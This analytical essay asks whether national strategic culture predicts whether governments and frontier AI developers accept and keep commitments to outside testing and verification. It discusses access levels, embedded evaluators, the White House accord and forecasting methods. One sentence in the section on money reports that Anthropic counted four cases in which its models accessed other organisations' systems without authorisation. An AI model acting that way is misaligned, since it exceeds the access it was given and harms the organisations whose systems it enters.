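# Does national strategic culture predict compliance with international AI verification and testing commitments?

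## What would strategic culture have to predict?

Strategic culture is the set of lasting beliefs about threat, conflict and the usefulness of force that a country's security policymakers share. The political scientist Jack Snyder coined the term in a 1977 study of Soviet nuclear doctrine for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Scholars still disagree about whether the definition should also include a country's habitual behaviour.

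American strategists had developed doctrines of limited nuclear war, in which both sides would hold back from certain targets and weapons. Snyder (1977), in *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, argued that these doctrines conflicted with deep-rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not observe the limits that Americans expected of them. He cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs can slowly change, and that the temptations and constraints of an actual crisis might matter independently of doctrine.

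A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence. A few companies and laboratories, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and governments and researchers want someone else to check those models. In outside testing, a body that the developer does not control evaluates a model, for example by having a chemist check whether it gives useful help with a nerve agent. Verification lets one party establish whether another is keeping an agreement. For example, an inspector might count the chips in a data centre and compare the total with the number its owner declared. A test can also serve as verification when the agreement is about how models perform on it.

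Officials who believe that their country arms only to protect itself, or that it should stay out of rules written by rival blocs, may view a foreign inspector differently from officials in an old alliance. Whether such elements of strategic culture predict anything depends on the outcome being predicted.

### Signing, granting access and keeping one's word

Discussions of AI agreements often don't distinguish between a government signing a commitment, a developer giving outsiders access, and either of them later doing what it promised. The first two are forms of acceptance, and the third is compliance.

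A developer can grant access when its government has signed nothing, and it can resist or ignore an agreement that its government has signed. Strategic culture describes the people who make security policy, so it applies most directly to a government's decision to sign. Executives, directors and company lawyers decide on access, at least where no law compels it, and many of them have never worked in security policy. In *Strategic Culture*, a review for the American military's Joint Staff, Kuznar, Heath and Popp (2023) make the general point that an analyst has to identify which groups influence a decision before asking what their culture is.

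The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a domestic agreement, shows how far apart in time the three acts can be. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). In early December, a researcher who counted only signatures would have scored all six companies the same, although the auditor deadline had not arrived and nobody could yet say who had complied.

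### Five levels of access

"Access" covers anything from a published table of test scores to a foreign official in the server room. A five-step scale keeps these apart.

| Level | Who examines what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer publishes its own results | In use, partly under state law in the US |
| 2 | Outsiders test a released model | In use |
| 3 | Outsiders test a model before release | In use, voluntary under US federal policy |
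| 4 | An outside auditor or evaluator works inside the company | New, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 5 | Foreign or international inspectors check training records or computing facilities | Proposed only |

At level 1, a developer tests its own model, for instance to see how much it helps with biological weapons, and publishes the results. Readers have to trust that the company ran the right tests and reported them fairly. California's SB 53 puts part of this into law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

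Level 2 needs little or nothing from the developer. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with a testing office in the US Commerce Department on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI then tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. They usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Anyone with a good set of questions can test a publicly sold model this way. The developer of an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, has no practical way to refuse. A level 2 test of such a model therefore reveals very little about its developer's willingness to accept scrutiny.

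Willingness starts to matter at level 3, because the developer has to hand over a product it has not yet sold. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to the Commerce Department's testers for some years, and the department announced in May 2026 that Google, xAI and Microsoft would do so too, according to iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*. The details later disappeared from the department's website. In June Trump signed an executive order under which federal agencies ask for up to 30 days with the most capable models before wider release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the final order rules out compulsory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A month can be expensive for a company in a close race, especially if the testers find something it has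 to fix.

Level 4 is the newest. In October 2026 Anthropic gave company computers, office space and internal tools, on a par with those of its own risk staff, to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR team as freely as to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

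OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements for four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reached level 4, but on noticeably different terms, so the level alone is a coarse measure. It also matters who pays. Anthropic funds the work of another embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasted this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

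Level 5 would involve foreigners. In the simplest version, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras so that declared chips do not leave. Nothing like this was in operation in December 2026. In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concluded that workable arrangements between the two countries still needed research, testing and talks with officials and companies. Diplomacy was at an even earlier stage. In September, American officials had proposed that the United States and China notify each other of serious AI incidents, a far smaller step than inspection. Trump had not yet approved the idea and China had not publicly said whether it would support it, according to NDTV Profit's *US-China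 AI Deal To Open Communication 'Hotline'; Trump To Take Final Call*.

This gap makes the theory hard to test. Levels 1 to 4 can operate entirely within one country. Strategic culture is mostly about threats from outside, so it should be most predictive at level 5, where there is no AI record to check it against. The closest substitutes are arms control, where states have admitted or refused foreign inspectors for decades, and cases in which foreign regulators have asked to inspect private companies.

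### Promises without an agreed test

Compliance is the hardest of the three outcomes to score because most current commitments are voluntary and many are vague. Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates security agreements with private companies, compared it with the agreements his team used to write, which by law had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. He argued in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that no one could ever show such words to be false. The signers used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly about standards.

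They also did not choose a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. Two companies could hire different auditors, ask them different questions and both declare that they had complied. The December 3 milestones are an improvement because an outsider can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date. It is much less clear what the auditor must examine, and a committee of the company's own board reviews compliance.

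Federal testing before release has a different problem, which is secrecy. The White House finished its framework for the 30-day reviews by the August deadline but would not disclose the contents, and the government classified both the benchmarks and the thresholds that determine which models qualify (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. If a company releases a model without a federal review, outsiders cannot tell whether it broke its commitment or the model fell below the threshold. The Commerce Department's testers are poorly equipped to resolve this. Their office has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has stopped publishing its research (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S.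 Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

People can disagree about whether even a fairly concrete promise has been kept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI presented its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that was plausibly true and welcomed the choice of assessors, but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. The same agreements may therefore comply with one promise and breach another.

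A statute only partly settles what counts as compliance. California, for example, is still working out which companies its law should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks must be. For now, it is sensible to score specific acts that leave a public record, such as whether an evaluator started work on time and published a report, and to record the rest as unknown. Treating silence as compliance would overstate compliance by the countries and companies that disclose least.

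### What a successful prediction would look like

Kuznar and colleagues hold that strategic culture is useful for security analysis only if it predicts some part of what an organisation does. They regard its influence on behaviour as an open question to be tested case by case. A successful prediction of compliance with AI verification and testing commitments would have to meet three conditions.

The analyst should describe a country's strategic culture from evidence that predates the decision, then commit to a forecast before the decision is made. Otherwise the analyst can infer a suspicious culture from a refusal to admit inspectors and then use that culture to explain the refusal. Snyder met this condition because he wrote about a war that had not happened, but the war never came, so nobody could check his forecast. Forecasts about AI commitments are easier to check because some of the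 commitments have dates only a few weeks or months away.

The prediction also has to specify who will do what, at which level of access, and by when. "No Chinese frontier developer will let a foreign evaluator test an unreleased model before 2028" could turn out to be wrong, whereas "China is wary of outside scrutiny" fits almost any outcome. Signing and compliance need separate forecasts, because a cautious government might rarely sign commitments but comply with those it does sign.

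The last and most demanding condition is that the forecast must beat one that ignores culture. A common way to compare forecasts is the Brier score. For each case, take the forecast probability of acceptance, subtract the result (1 if the developer accepted, 0 if it refused), and square the difference. The score is the average over all cases, and lower is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight of ten developers accept testing before release. A forecaster who ignores culture and gives each of them an 80% chance scores 0.16. A second forecaster gives 95% to seven developers from countries with a supposedly open strategic culture and 40% to three from supposedly wary ones. She beats the first forecaster, with a score of about 0.07, if both refusals come from the wary group, but does worse, with about 0.29, if both come from the open group.

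Strategic culture has to improve on the forecasts of someone who already knows what a developer stands to gain or lose from inspection, what its government is demanding, and whether any institution exists to carry out the inspection. Beating a flat 80% forecast is not enough, because frontier developers are few and sit in a handful of countries that differ in their laws, markets and domestic politics as well as their strategic cultures. A forecast that only separates American from Chinese companies could succeed because of any of these differences.

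## Can strategic culture be measured independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain?

The main objection to strategic culture as an explanation is that the argument is often circular. An analyst might infer a secretive culture only from officials' refusal to admit inspectors, then use that culture to explain the refusal. If the officials had admitted the inspectors, the analyst could have inferred an open culture and used it to explain that decision, so no decision could count against the theory.

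Some definitions of strategic culture include behaviour, which makes it circular to use them to explain behaviour. Snyder's original definition included "patterns of habitual behavior" alongside ideas and emotional responses. Kuznar and colleagues reviewed 22 published definitions and found behaviour, practices or traditions in several of them. Their own definition includes behaviour only if it is repeated and traditional, such as a way of fighting that military academies teach, and leaves out one-off decisions.

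Strategic culture is easier to separate from behaviour when a country first refuses inspectors than when it refuses for the fifth time. After four refusals, refusing is a pattern and counts as part of the country's culture, so using culture to predict a fifth means little more than saying the country will probably do what it did last time. This may well be a good forecast, but anyone who knew the country's record could make it without the concept of culture. For the concept to add something, analysts need evidence of what officials believe that doesn't come from the decisions they want to explain.

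### Four generations of research

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who works on China, sorted research on strategic culture into four generations in his lecture *Caveat Emptor* (2023). He found faults in every generation, including his own.

| Period | What scholars meant by strategic culture | Fault, according to Johnston |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s–1980s | Ways of thinking and acting about force that give a country its own dominant beliefs | It explained everything, nothing could refute it, and it encouraged stereotypes |
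| 1980s | Widely available ideas about violence that make force against a supposed enemy look legitimate | It justified strategic choices and did not explain them |
| 1990s | Taken-for-granted ideas about what military force is for and how well it works, which produce a ranking of options | It concentrated on grand strategy and treated culture as an explanatory variable, not a context |
| 2000s onwards | Shared beliefs about collective identity, which define threats, the military's role and how it should operate | It mixed parts of all the earlier work and still concentrated on the national level |

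The earliest group includes Snyder and Colin Gray, a British-American strategist who became its main defender. Johnston's own work dates from the 1990s.

The view from the 1980s is a problem for anyone who infers beliefs from official statements. A minister who says that foreign testing of AI models would violate national sovereignty may believe it, or may have decided to protect a domestic company and then picked the most respectable reason available. A public speech looks the same in both cases. Internal documents and professional training materials are better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them while a decision is still open.

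### Coding beliefs from texts

Johnston's answer to the circle is to measure beliefs first and look at behaviour afterwards. He begins with three questions that any group of strategists must answer, at least implicitly:

- How frequent is conflict in human affairs?
- Are disputes zero-sum, so that whatever one side gains the other loses?
- How well does violence work?

Each answer can run from low to high, so the three answers together are a point inside a cube. Johnston calls the people in one corner hyper-militarist. They think conflict is constant, disputes are zero-sum and force is effective. The hyper-pacifists are in the opposite corner.

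The answers should lead to a ranked list of preferences. Officials in the hyper-militarist corner should prefer attacking to waiting behind defences, and rank compromise last. This ranking makes the theory testable. If officials whose writings put them in that corner keep choosing compromise when they are strong enough to attack, either the coder has misread them or their beliefs aren't driving their decisions.

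The evidence comes from what strategists write and say. A coder collects their metaphors, such as the Chinese expression "peace genes", and their historical analogies, such as Munich, Vietnam or China's "century of humiliation". She also collects causal claims that they take for granted, for example that anyone who wants peace should prepare for war. Consistent omissions are also evidence, provided the coder decided beforehand to look for them. An example would be if a country's strategists never wrote that an inspection might reassure a rival.

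Finally, the analyst compares culture with other explanations. Johnston considers it bad analysis to assume that a factor explains an outcome without testing it against others. A strategic culture can exist and still not explain a decision, because an organisation's standard procedures, domestic opposition, a leader's personality or an adversary's actions may have kept it from shaping the outcome. According to the research firm NSI, which summarised the lecture, the texts can indicate whether a government is more militaristic but do not always predict its decisions. In his earlier study of imperial China, Johnston had likewise concluded that one of the traditions he found was largely symbolic.

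Applying the method to inspection takes an extra step, because none of the three questions mentions it. Suppose a coder establishes that a country's officials see disputes as zero-sum. They might refuse inspectors because anything an inspector learns helps the rival, or insist on inspectors because they expect the rival to cheat. An analyst who chooses between these predictions after the decision is reasoning in a circle, even if she measured the belief properly. A more careful forecast would be that such officials will press for wide access to the other side's data centres and offer narrow access to their own. That forecast could be proved wrong, and it covers the terms of access, which a yes-or-no forecast would miss.

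### Gray's objection

Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, argued that separating ideas from behaviour was a mistake from the start, like a doctor treating body and mind as entirely separate. Everyone who makes strategy has absorbed ideas about force from their upbringing and training, and the same ideas have shaped the organisations they work in, including their procedures and weapons. Nobody can isolate what culture contributes, because there is no strategist without a culture to compare them with. Gray recognised that this left no way to study cause and effect, but he thought it was a mistake to ask the question.

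Gray's best example is Britain in the First World War. The British had a maritime strategic culture, yet from 1916 to 1918 they fought a mass land war on the European continent. On Johnston's approach, culture seems to have failed to predict this. Gray replied that culture explains why the role felt so foreign to the British, and noted that between the wars much of the public and many military experts decided Britain should never do it again. However, his reply does not explain why Britain took on the role.

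This leaves little room for prediction, as Gray acknowledged. He wrote that many things can trigger behaviour, so policymakers should use strategic culture to interpret what a rival does. He recalled that American arms control specialists in the 1980s had looked unsuccessfully for a Soviet equivalent of their idea of strategic stability, roughly the condition in which neither side has a reason to strike first. A negotiator who knew this could avoid drafting a treaty around a concept that only one side used. In talks about AI, similar knowledge might help a negotiator judge whether a request for more time is a polite refusal or a real delay. Such knowledge is useful, but it doesn't provide a probability that anyone could later check against the outcome.

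Gray came close to a testable prediction in one place, where he said he thought that people under pressure, with little time to study a problem, fall back on "cultural instinct". If he was right, strategic culture should predict best when a government has only hours to answer, for instance when a foreign government asks for access after a serious AI incident. It should predict worst for agreements that officials negotiate over several years, and most proposals for AI inspection are for agreements of this kind.

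Gray and Johnston disagreed less than their tone suggests. Gray admitted that his own early writing may have seemed careless about causes and "perilously tautological". He allowed that it might be better to reserve "culture" for ideas and attitudes and call the behaviour "style", which is nearly what Johnston wanted, and he recommended that readers combine the two approaches if they could. Johnston's reply, *Strategic cultures revisited* (1999), accepted that they agreed on a great deal, including that strategic cultures are critical to explaining how groups think and act on questions of force. Gray later put his view more mildly in a 2006 essay, available again in *From the Archives* (2026) from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank. He described culture as a potential influence that is always present, "sometimes pressing hard, sometimes not". A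 forecaster would want to know when it presses hard, and Gray had no general answer beyond his remark about haste.

### Can anyone settle the dispute?

Poore's *What is the context?* (2003) found inconsistencies on both sides. Gray had claimed that culture surrounds everything strategists do, but he had also written that geography and other constraints often stop them from acting on it. Poore argued that if culture is everywhere, it can't also be one influence among several that scholars can compare with the rest. He raised the same objection to cultural instinct, arguing that if people act more culturally in a crisis than at other times, culture can't be the context of all their actions.

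Johnston criticised Gray for treating nations as if each had a fixed character, but Poore argued that Johnston also had to specify what a hawkish tradition essentially was in order to test whether it influenced Chinese decisions. It was also unclear how anyone could measure a cultural influence, or establish why it arose in one place and how decision-makers absorbed it. Poore's own view was closer to Gray's. He recommended treating culture as "context all the way down", so that even material facts such as weapons get their meaning from it. He accepted that this made a tautology inevitable and urged scholars to write detailed descriptions of particular cases.

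Part of the measurement problem can be solved by having two coders read the same documents separately, without knowing what the government went on to decide, and then compare their results. If they often disagree, the category is too vague to use. If they agree, they have a measure that does not depend on the decision, although they still haven't shown that the belief influenced it. Poore's alternative doesn't suit this question because it gives up prediction. A rich description of why a government turned inspectors away is worth reading, but it can't be used to predict whether the next government will do the same.

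Poore also recorded that Johnston changed his position. Johnston first tested culture against a purely material model, in which states maximise their power. He later decided that this contrast was hard to sustain and compared one set of ideas with another instead. The same problem arises with AI companies, because a developer's commercial interest in refusing an inspection depends partly on what its executives believe about competitors and regulators. A forecaster can still compare predictions with and without culture, because the baseline only has to leave out the coded belief and can include other ideas.

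In his 1998 article *Culture Clash*, the American political scientist Michael Desch argued that culture at best supplements realist explanations, which attribute what states do mainly to the distribution of power among them. His conclusion fits this test well. Gray called the contrast between cultural and realist theories invalid, because the people who carry out realist policies have cultures too. That is true, but it doesn't refute Desch's claim. Officials with very different upbringings may still respond to the same military threat in the same way, and a forecaster who knows about the threat then gains nothing from studying their upbringing.

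The critics also disagreed about what was wrong with the early research. Johnston considered it untestable, whereas Desch thought it made clear, testable predictions, though he believed it had been largely discredited. Each description fits some of it. Snyder's warning about limited nuclear war was specific enough to test, but no Soviet action could have contradicted the claim that everything the Soviet Union did expressed its culture.

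### Rival cultures and changing ones

Even a reliable measure might capture the views of the wrong people, because a country can have more than one strategic culture. Johnston identified elements of at least three in China. One is hyper-militarist and combines Maoist ideas of struggle, Leninist fears of ideological contamination, and hostile ethnic stereotypes. Another is ordinary power politics, in which national interests conflict but partly overlap, and states use both force and institutions to defend their sovereignty. The third is a liberal internationalist belief that trade and multilateral institutions will keep conflict under control.

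Officials of the first kind would plausibly see a foreign inspector of AI laboratories as an enemy agent. Those of the second might grant access in exchange for equal access, and those of the third might welcome an international inspectorate. A forecast based on "Chinese strategic culture" in general would miss these differences. The analyst has to identify the deciding group from evidence such as appointments or committee memberships. If she waits to see which view prevails and then declares it dominant, she is again inferring the culture from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

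Studies of organisations within a country may be more reliable than studies of national strategic culture. Kuznar and colleagues report that Twomey (2008), in *Lacunae in the Study of Culture in International Security*, judged the organisational studies more logically consistent and better supported. For AI, this would mean studying the security ministry, the testing office and the company separately. National strategic culture would then explain less of a country's compliance.

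If strategic culture changes slowly, it also cannot by itself explain a quick change in policy. Gray held that it does change slowly, and that anything people can substantially reshape from one decade to the next should not be called strategic culture. Participants in a 2005 workshop for the US Defense Department agreed that it changes more slowly than other political influences. Yet the White House sharply cut the period for federal testing between the draft and final versions of its June order, while American strategic culture presumably stayed the same.

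Beliefs do sometimes change quickly. Gray cited the Soviet Union in the second half of the 1980s, where a radical change in ideology led to a radical change in foreign policy with no matching change in American military strength. This is good evidence that ideas can matter independently of power, but a forecaster who had relied on seventy years of Soviet habits would have been misled. The possibility of rapid change also lets an analyst excuse almost any failed forecast by saying that the culture has changed. To rule that out, she would have to say in advance what new language in official texts would count as a change, and then find it in documents written before the decision she was forecasting.

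The analyst's own culture can also bias the measurement. Strategists have long worried about mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as they do, and the study of strategic culture was partly meant to correct this. Johnston warned of the opposite error, "maximum difference imaging", in which analysts stereotype the other side and fail to examine their own. He thought the United States and China were especially prone to it. Americans commonly picture the Chinese as masters of long-term planning and deception, while Chinese writers picture Americans as bent on hegemony and themselves as naturally peaceful.

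A stereotype of deception is particularly damaging in a study of inspection, because nothing can disprove it. Someone who believes the stereotype will conclude that a Chinese laboratory has something to hide if it refuses an outside evaluator, and that the visit is a show if it admits one. A Chinese analyst who treats every American verification proposal as an attempt at domination makes the same mistake.

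Gray was more tolerant of generalisations about nations, and thought some stereotyping unavoidable and sometimes accurate. Many American soldiers entered the Second World War expecting the German army to be rigid, while British soldiers correctly expected it to be flexible. But the British were right because they had fought that army before, so the example supports generalising from experience of the behaviour in question. Nobody has comparable experience of any country under international AI inspection. Johnston advises analysts to avoid national labels altogether. They should write that the present decision-makers in Beijing hold beliefs of a certain type, and allow that officials in their own government may hold the same ones.

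Kuznar and colleagues noticed that scholars of Russia tend to find strategic culture important, whereas Johnston and Twomey found little connection between Chinese strategic ideas and Chinese behaviour. The two countries may really differ, but the contrast may also come from the methods used, since it is much easier to trace a decision back to a country's history than to show that one could have predicted it from that history.

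### How far should one belief move a forecast?

Suppose coders have avoided all these problems. For each of 200 requests for outside testing, they have read official documents written before the request and marked whether protecting sovereignty appears as a reason for caution. In this invented example, half the requests were refused, and the "protects sovereignty" code appears in 80% of the refusals and 60% of the acceptances.

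This sounds like a substantial difference. Yet the code appears in 80 refusals and 60 acceptances, 140 cases in all, and 80 out of 140 is about 57%. A forecaster who began with an even chance of refusal should therefore move only to 57% on finding the code. In terms of odds, she multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the two frequencies:

odds of refusal = (50 / 50) × (80 / 60) = 4 to 3, or about 57%

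She would learn more from finding no such language. The code is missing from 20 refusals and 40 acceptances, so the chance of refusal falls to one third. Over all 200 cases, using the code improves the Brier score, the measure of forecasting error from the previous section, from 0.25 to about 0.24. Finding the code changes the forecast even less when refusals are rarer. If one request in five normally ends in refusal, finding the code raises the probability of refusal from 20% to 25%.

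The code is weak because many of the governments and developers that accept testing use the same language. Almost any government will say it protects its sovereignty. A rarer statement, such as a written rule that foreigners may never examine a certain class of computer, could be far more informative. If it appeared in 40% of refusals and 5% of acceptances, finding it would raise the probability of refusal from 50% to 89%.

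Adding more documents does not solve the problem, because officials copy one another's phrases, and five speeches from the same ministry may contain hardly more information than one. An analyst who found the sovereignty language in all five and treated each as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 4/3 five times and arrive at 81%. Coders who know the outcome can distort the forecast even more. If they start treating the refusal itself as a sign of concern for sovereignty, the code will appear in all the refusals and eventually in very few of the acceptances, making the forecast look almost perfect for past cases.

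Even the 57% may have nothing to do with culture. Developers without foreign customers might account for three quarters of the refusals and one quarter of the acceptances. The sovereignty language might also appear in 90% of cases involving such developers and 50% of the others, regardless of whether the request was accepted. These hypothetical figures reproduce the 80% and 60% exactly. A forecaster who knew only that a developer had no foreign customers would put the chance of refusal at 75%, and reading its government's speeches would not change her estimate.

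## How could culture, money, politics and institutions each lead a developer to accept or refuse inspection?

A correlation between official language and refusals can't establish why developers refuse inspection. An analyst learns more by tracing how each influence would reach the people who decide. Those people usually work for a company and may learn about their government's beliefs from the newspapers.

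### From an official's belief to a company's decision

For strategic culture to cause a refusal, security officials must first hold a wary belief, then use it to interpret a particular inspector's motives, and then turn that interpretation into a law or an informal instruction. That law or instruction must then lead the developer to refuse an inspection it would otherwise have accepted.

Even if documents show that the belief exists, the officials who wrote them may not be the ones who handle the request. A defence ministry might regard every foreign visitor as a spy, while the trade ministry negotiating the visit wants foreign investment.

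A wary official also won't necessarily distrust every inspector. She might accept that a chemist from a neutral country only wants to know whether a model helps people make nerve agents. The best evidence would be officials' internal assessments of the same visit, with the same equipment and access, if it were made by inspectors from different places. If officials objected only to a rival's inspectors, the reason could be culture, or it could be a sound estimate of which governments pass secrets to their own companies. If they objected just as strongly to an international body with no AI industry behind it, a general suspicion of outsiders would be more plausible. Culture wouldn't explain a refusal based on good intelligence that a particular inspector is a spy, because officials from any background would turn him away.

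Suspicion affects a private developer only when somebody acts on it. A law that requires permission for foreign visits leaves a public record, and its drafts may reveal why officials wanted it. If an official instead phones a company and advises it to postpone a visit, an analyst would have to look for indirect signs, such as several companies pulling out of unrelated testing agreements in the same week. Many suspicions probably never affect a developer, because a legislature can reject the bill or the security ministry may have no authority over a company that does only civilian work. Governments' power over companies varies greatly between countries, and Beijing's leverage over Chinese companies is an obvious case to examine.

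Finally, the instruction has to change the outcome. A developer that had already decided to refuse inspection to protect its trade secrets would have refused without the instruction. The most persuasive case would be a company that agreed to an inspection, then withdrew after receiving an instruction, while its commercial position stayed the same. If companies under the same law and the same instruction made different choices, something within the companies would have to explain the difference.

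Many private developers have no contact with the officials who hold these beliefs, but the largest American ones do. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the December deadlines with six companies. This contact produced a promise of more outside scrutiny, though by auditors the companies hire. The same officials might give very different advice about a request from a foreign government.

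Executives could also share the officials' beliefs without meeting them, because they grew up in the same country or hired former intelligence officers. This explanation would have fewer steps, but it would no longer be about strategic culture. An analyst who proposed it would need evidence about the executives themselves.

Each extra link between culture and refusal weakens the prediction. Suppose, with invented figures, that wary officials see an inspector as hostile in 70% of cases, that half of those cases lead to a law or an instruction, and that 80% of these laws and instructions cause a refusal that would not otherwise have happened. Culture then causes a refusal in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 28%, of the cases involving wary officials. In the other 72%, their wariness makes no difference, even if an analyst has measured it perfectly.

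### Money

Commercial incentives reach the decision more directly, because the executives who weigh them also decide on access.

A developer has a strong reason to accept testing when a customer requires it for a sale or a government requires it for market entry. The clearest evidence of this incentive would be a company that accepted inspection in a country that required it but refused the same inspection where it had nothing to sell. The incentive disappears if buyers don't ask for testing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommended that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence.

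Investors and insurers could also give a developer reason to accept inspection. An investor might want an audit before putting in money, and an insurer might charge an audited company less. But some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, which would leave them no reason to reward an audit. Brundage and colleagues urged governments to settle those requests quickly.

Liability can lead a company to accept or refuse inspection. After an accident, a favourable audit is evidence that the company took care, but a report that had identified the fault beforehand would help anyone suing it. Recent incidents may also make executives more likely to want an outside evaluator, whatever their government believes about foreigners. Three signatories of the White House accord had disclosed incidents before they signed it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had counted four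 cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The main commercial reason to refuse inspection is fear of losing trade secrets. An evaluator who learns how a company trained its model could take the method to a competitor. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, whom they pay to attack their own systems. They suggested, for instance, letting only some members of an audit team see certain material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

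A developer that refuses an open-ended visit but accepts a restricted one was probably worried about its secrets. If it still refuses when the evaluator would see nothing confidential and a large market depends on the result, the refusal is hard to explain commercially.

Security officials sometimes create market incentives. A ministry can refuse to buy from any company that admits foreign inspectors, and a company's refusal of inspection will then look like a sensible commercial decision. To find out whether culture was behind the refusal, an analyst would have to establish why the ministry adopted the rule.

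### Domestic politics

An election can change a government's position on inspection. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009) studied a promise by International Monetary Fund (IMF) members not to restrict certain international payments. The promise constrained governments less after the executive moved from right to left, although it still had a significant effect. If AI commitments work the same way, acceptance and compliance should shift after some elections even when the security officials and their doctrine stay the same. A developer may not follow each shift, because the next government could reverse it and it is troublesome to dismiss and rehire evaluators.

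Companies also influence the rules that later bind them. If a clause on foreign inspection disappears from a bill after developers object to it, and the security ministry never mentioned it, lobbying is a better explanation than strategic culture. To check this, an analyst would have to compare drafts of the bill with the companies' submissions.

Agencies within one government may want different things. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and sometimes NASA all helped form American positions on arms control. The president had to reconcile or overrule their differing views before American negotiators had a position. In talks on AI, an intelligence agency might oppose foreign testers whom a commerce department would welcome. If the decision changed when responsibility moved from one agency to the other,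 rivalry between them would explain the outcome. This explanation is harder to separate from culture if each agency has a lasting culture of its own.

Supporters of an agreement may also have to give its opponents something in return. *The Ratification Premium*, a study of American arms control, argues that when politicians who favour restraint cut weapons under a treaty, increases in weapons outside it partly offset the cuts. A government could make a similar bargain over AI by accepting foreign tests of commercial models but exempting military ones. A researcher who recorded only the acceptance would overestimate how open the country had become.

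### Institutional limits

Sometimes a developer goes uninspected because nobody with the authority and skill to inspect it has asked. A dataset that records only whether an inspection took place would count this as a refusal. Before recording a refusal, an analyst has to check that an inspector asked for access, had a legal right to ask, and had someone available to do the work.

Skilled evaluators are scarce, and some kinds of inspection are beyond all of them. Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The lowest is the best current practice. They recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers and judged the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. A treaty that required this today would fail everywhere, even in countries whose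 officials wanted it.

Secrecy law can also obstruct inspection. A foreign evaluator without a security clearance can't see a classified test, so a company may be unable to prove to her that it passed. This could happen in the United States, where the government has classified the thresholds for its own model reviews, even if both the company and the officials supported the inspection.

If institutional limits are the real reason developers refuse inspection, acceptance should rise among developers from both wary and open countries after a government hires evaluators, grants clearances or gives its testing office legal powers. If developers keep refusing once capable inspectors are available, this explanation is wrong.

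Where public institutions are too weak to inspect AI systems, developers can invite private evaluators instead, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. These evaluations usually run under individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and Brundage and colleagues warned that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The weakness of public institutions may also be deliberate, even if it looks accidental. A government that distrusts inspection can underfund its testing office, and a company that dislikes inspection can lobby it to do so.

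### When would culture tip the balance?

These influences can be put into a single inequality if one is willing to express them in money. A developer accepts inspection when

m + p > l + d + c

Here m is the market value of accepting inspection, such as sales that depend on a test, and p is the penalties that accepting avoids. The terms that weigh against accepting are l, the expected loss from leaked secrets; d, the direct burden of staff time and delay; and c, any extra reluctance that comes from strategic culture after the analyst has counted everything else.

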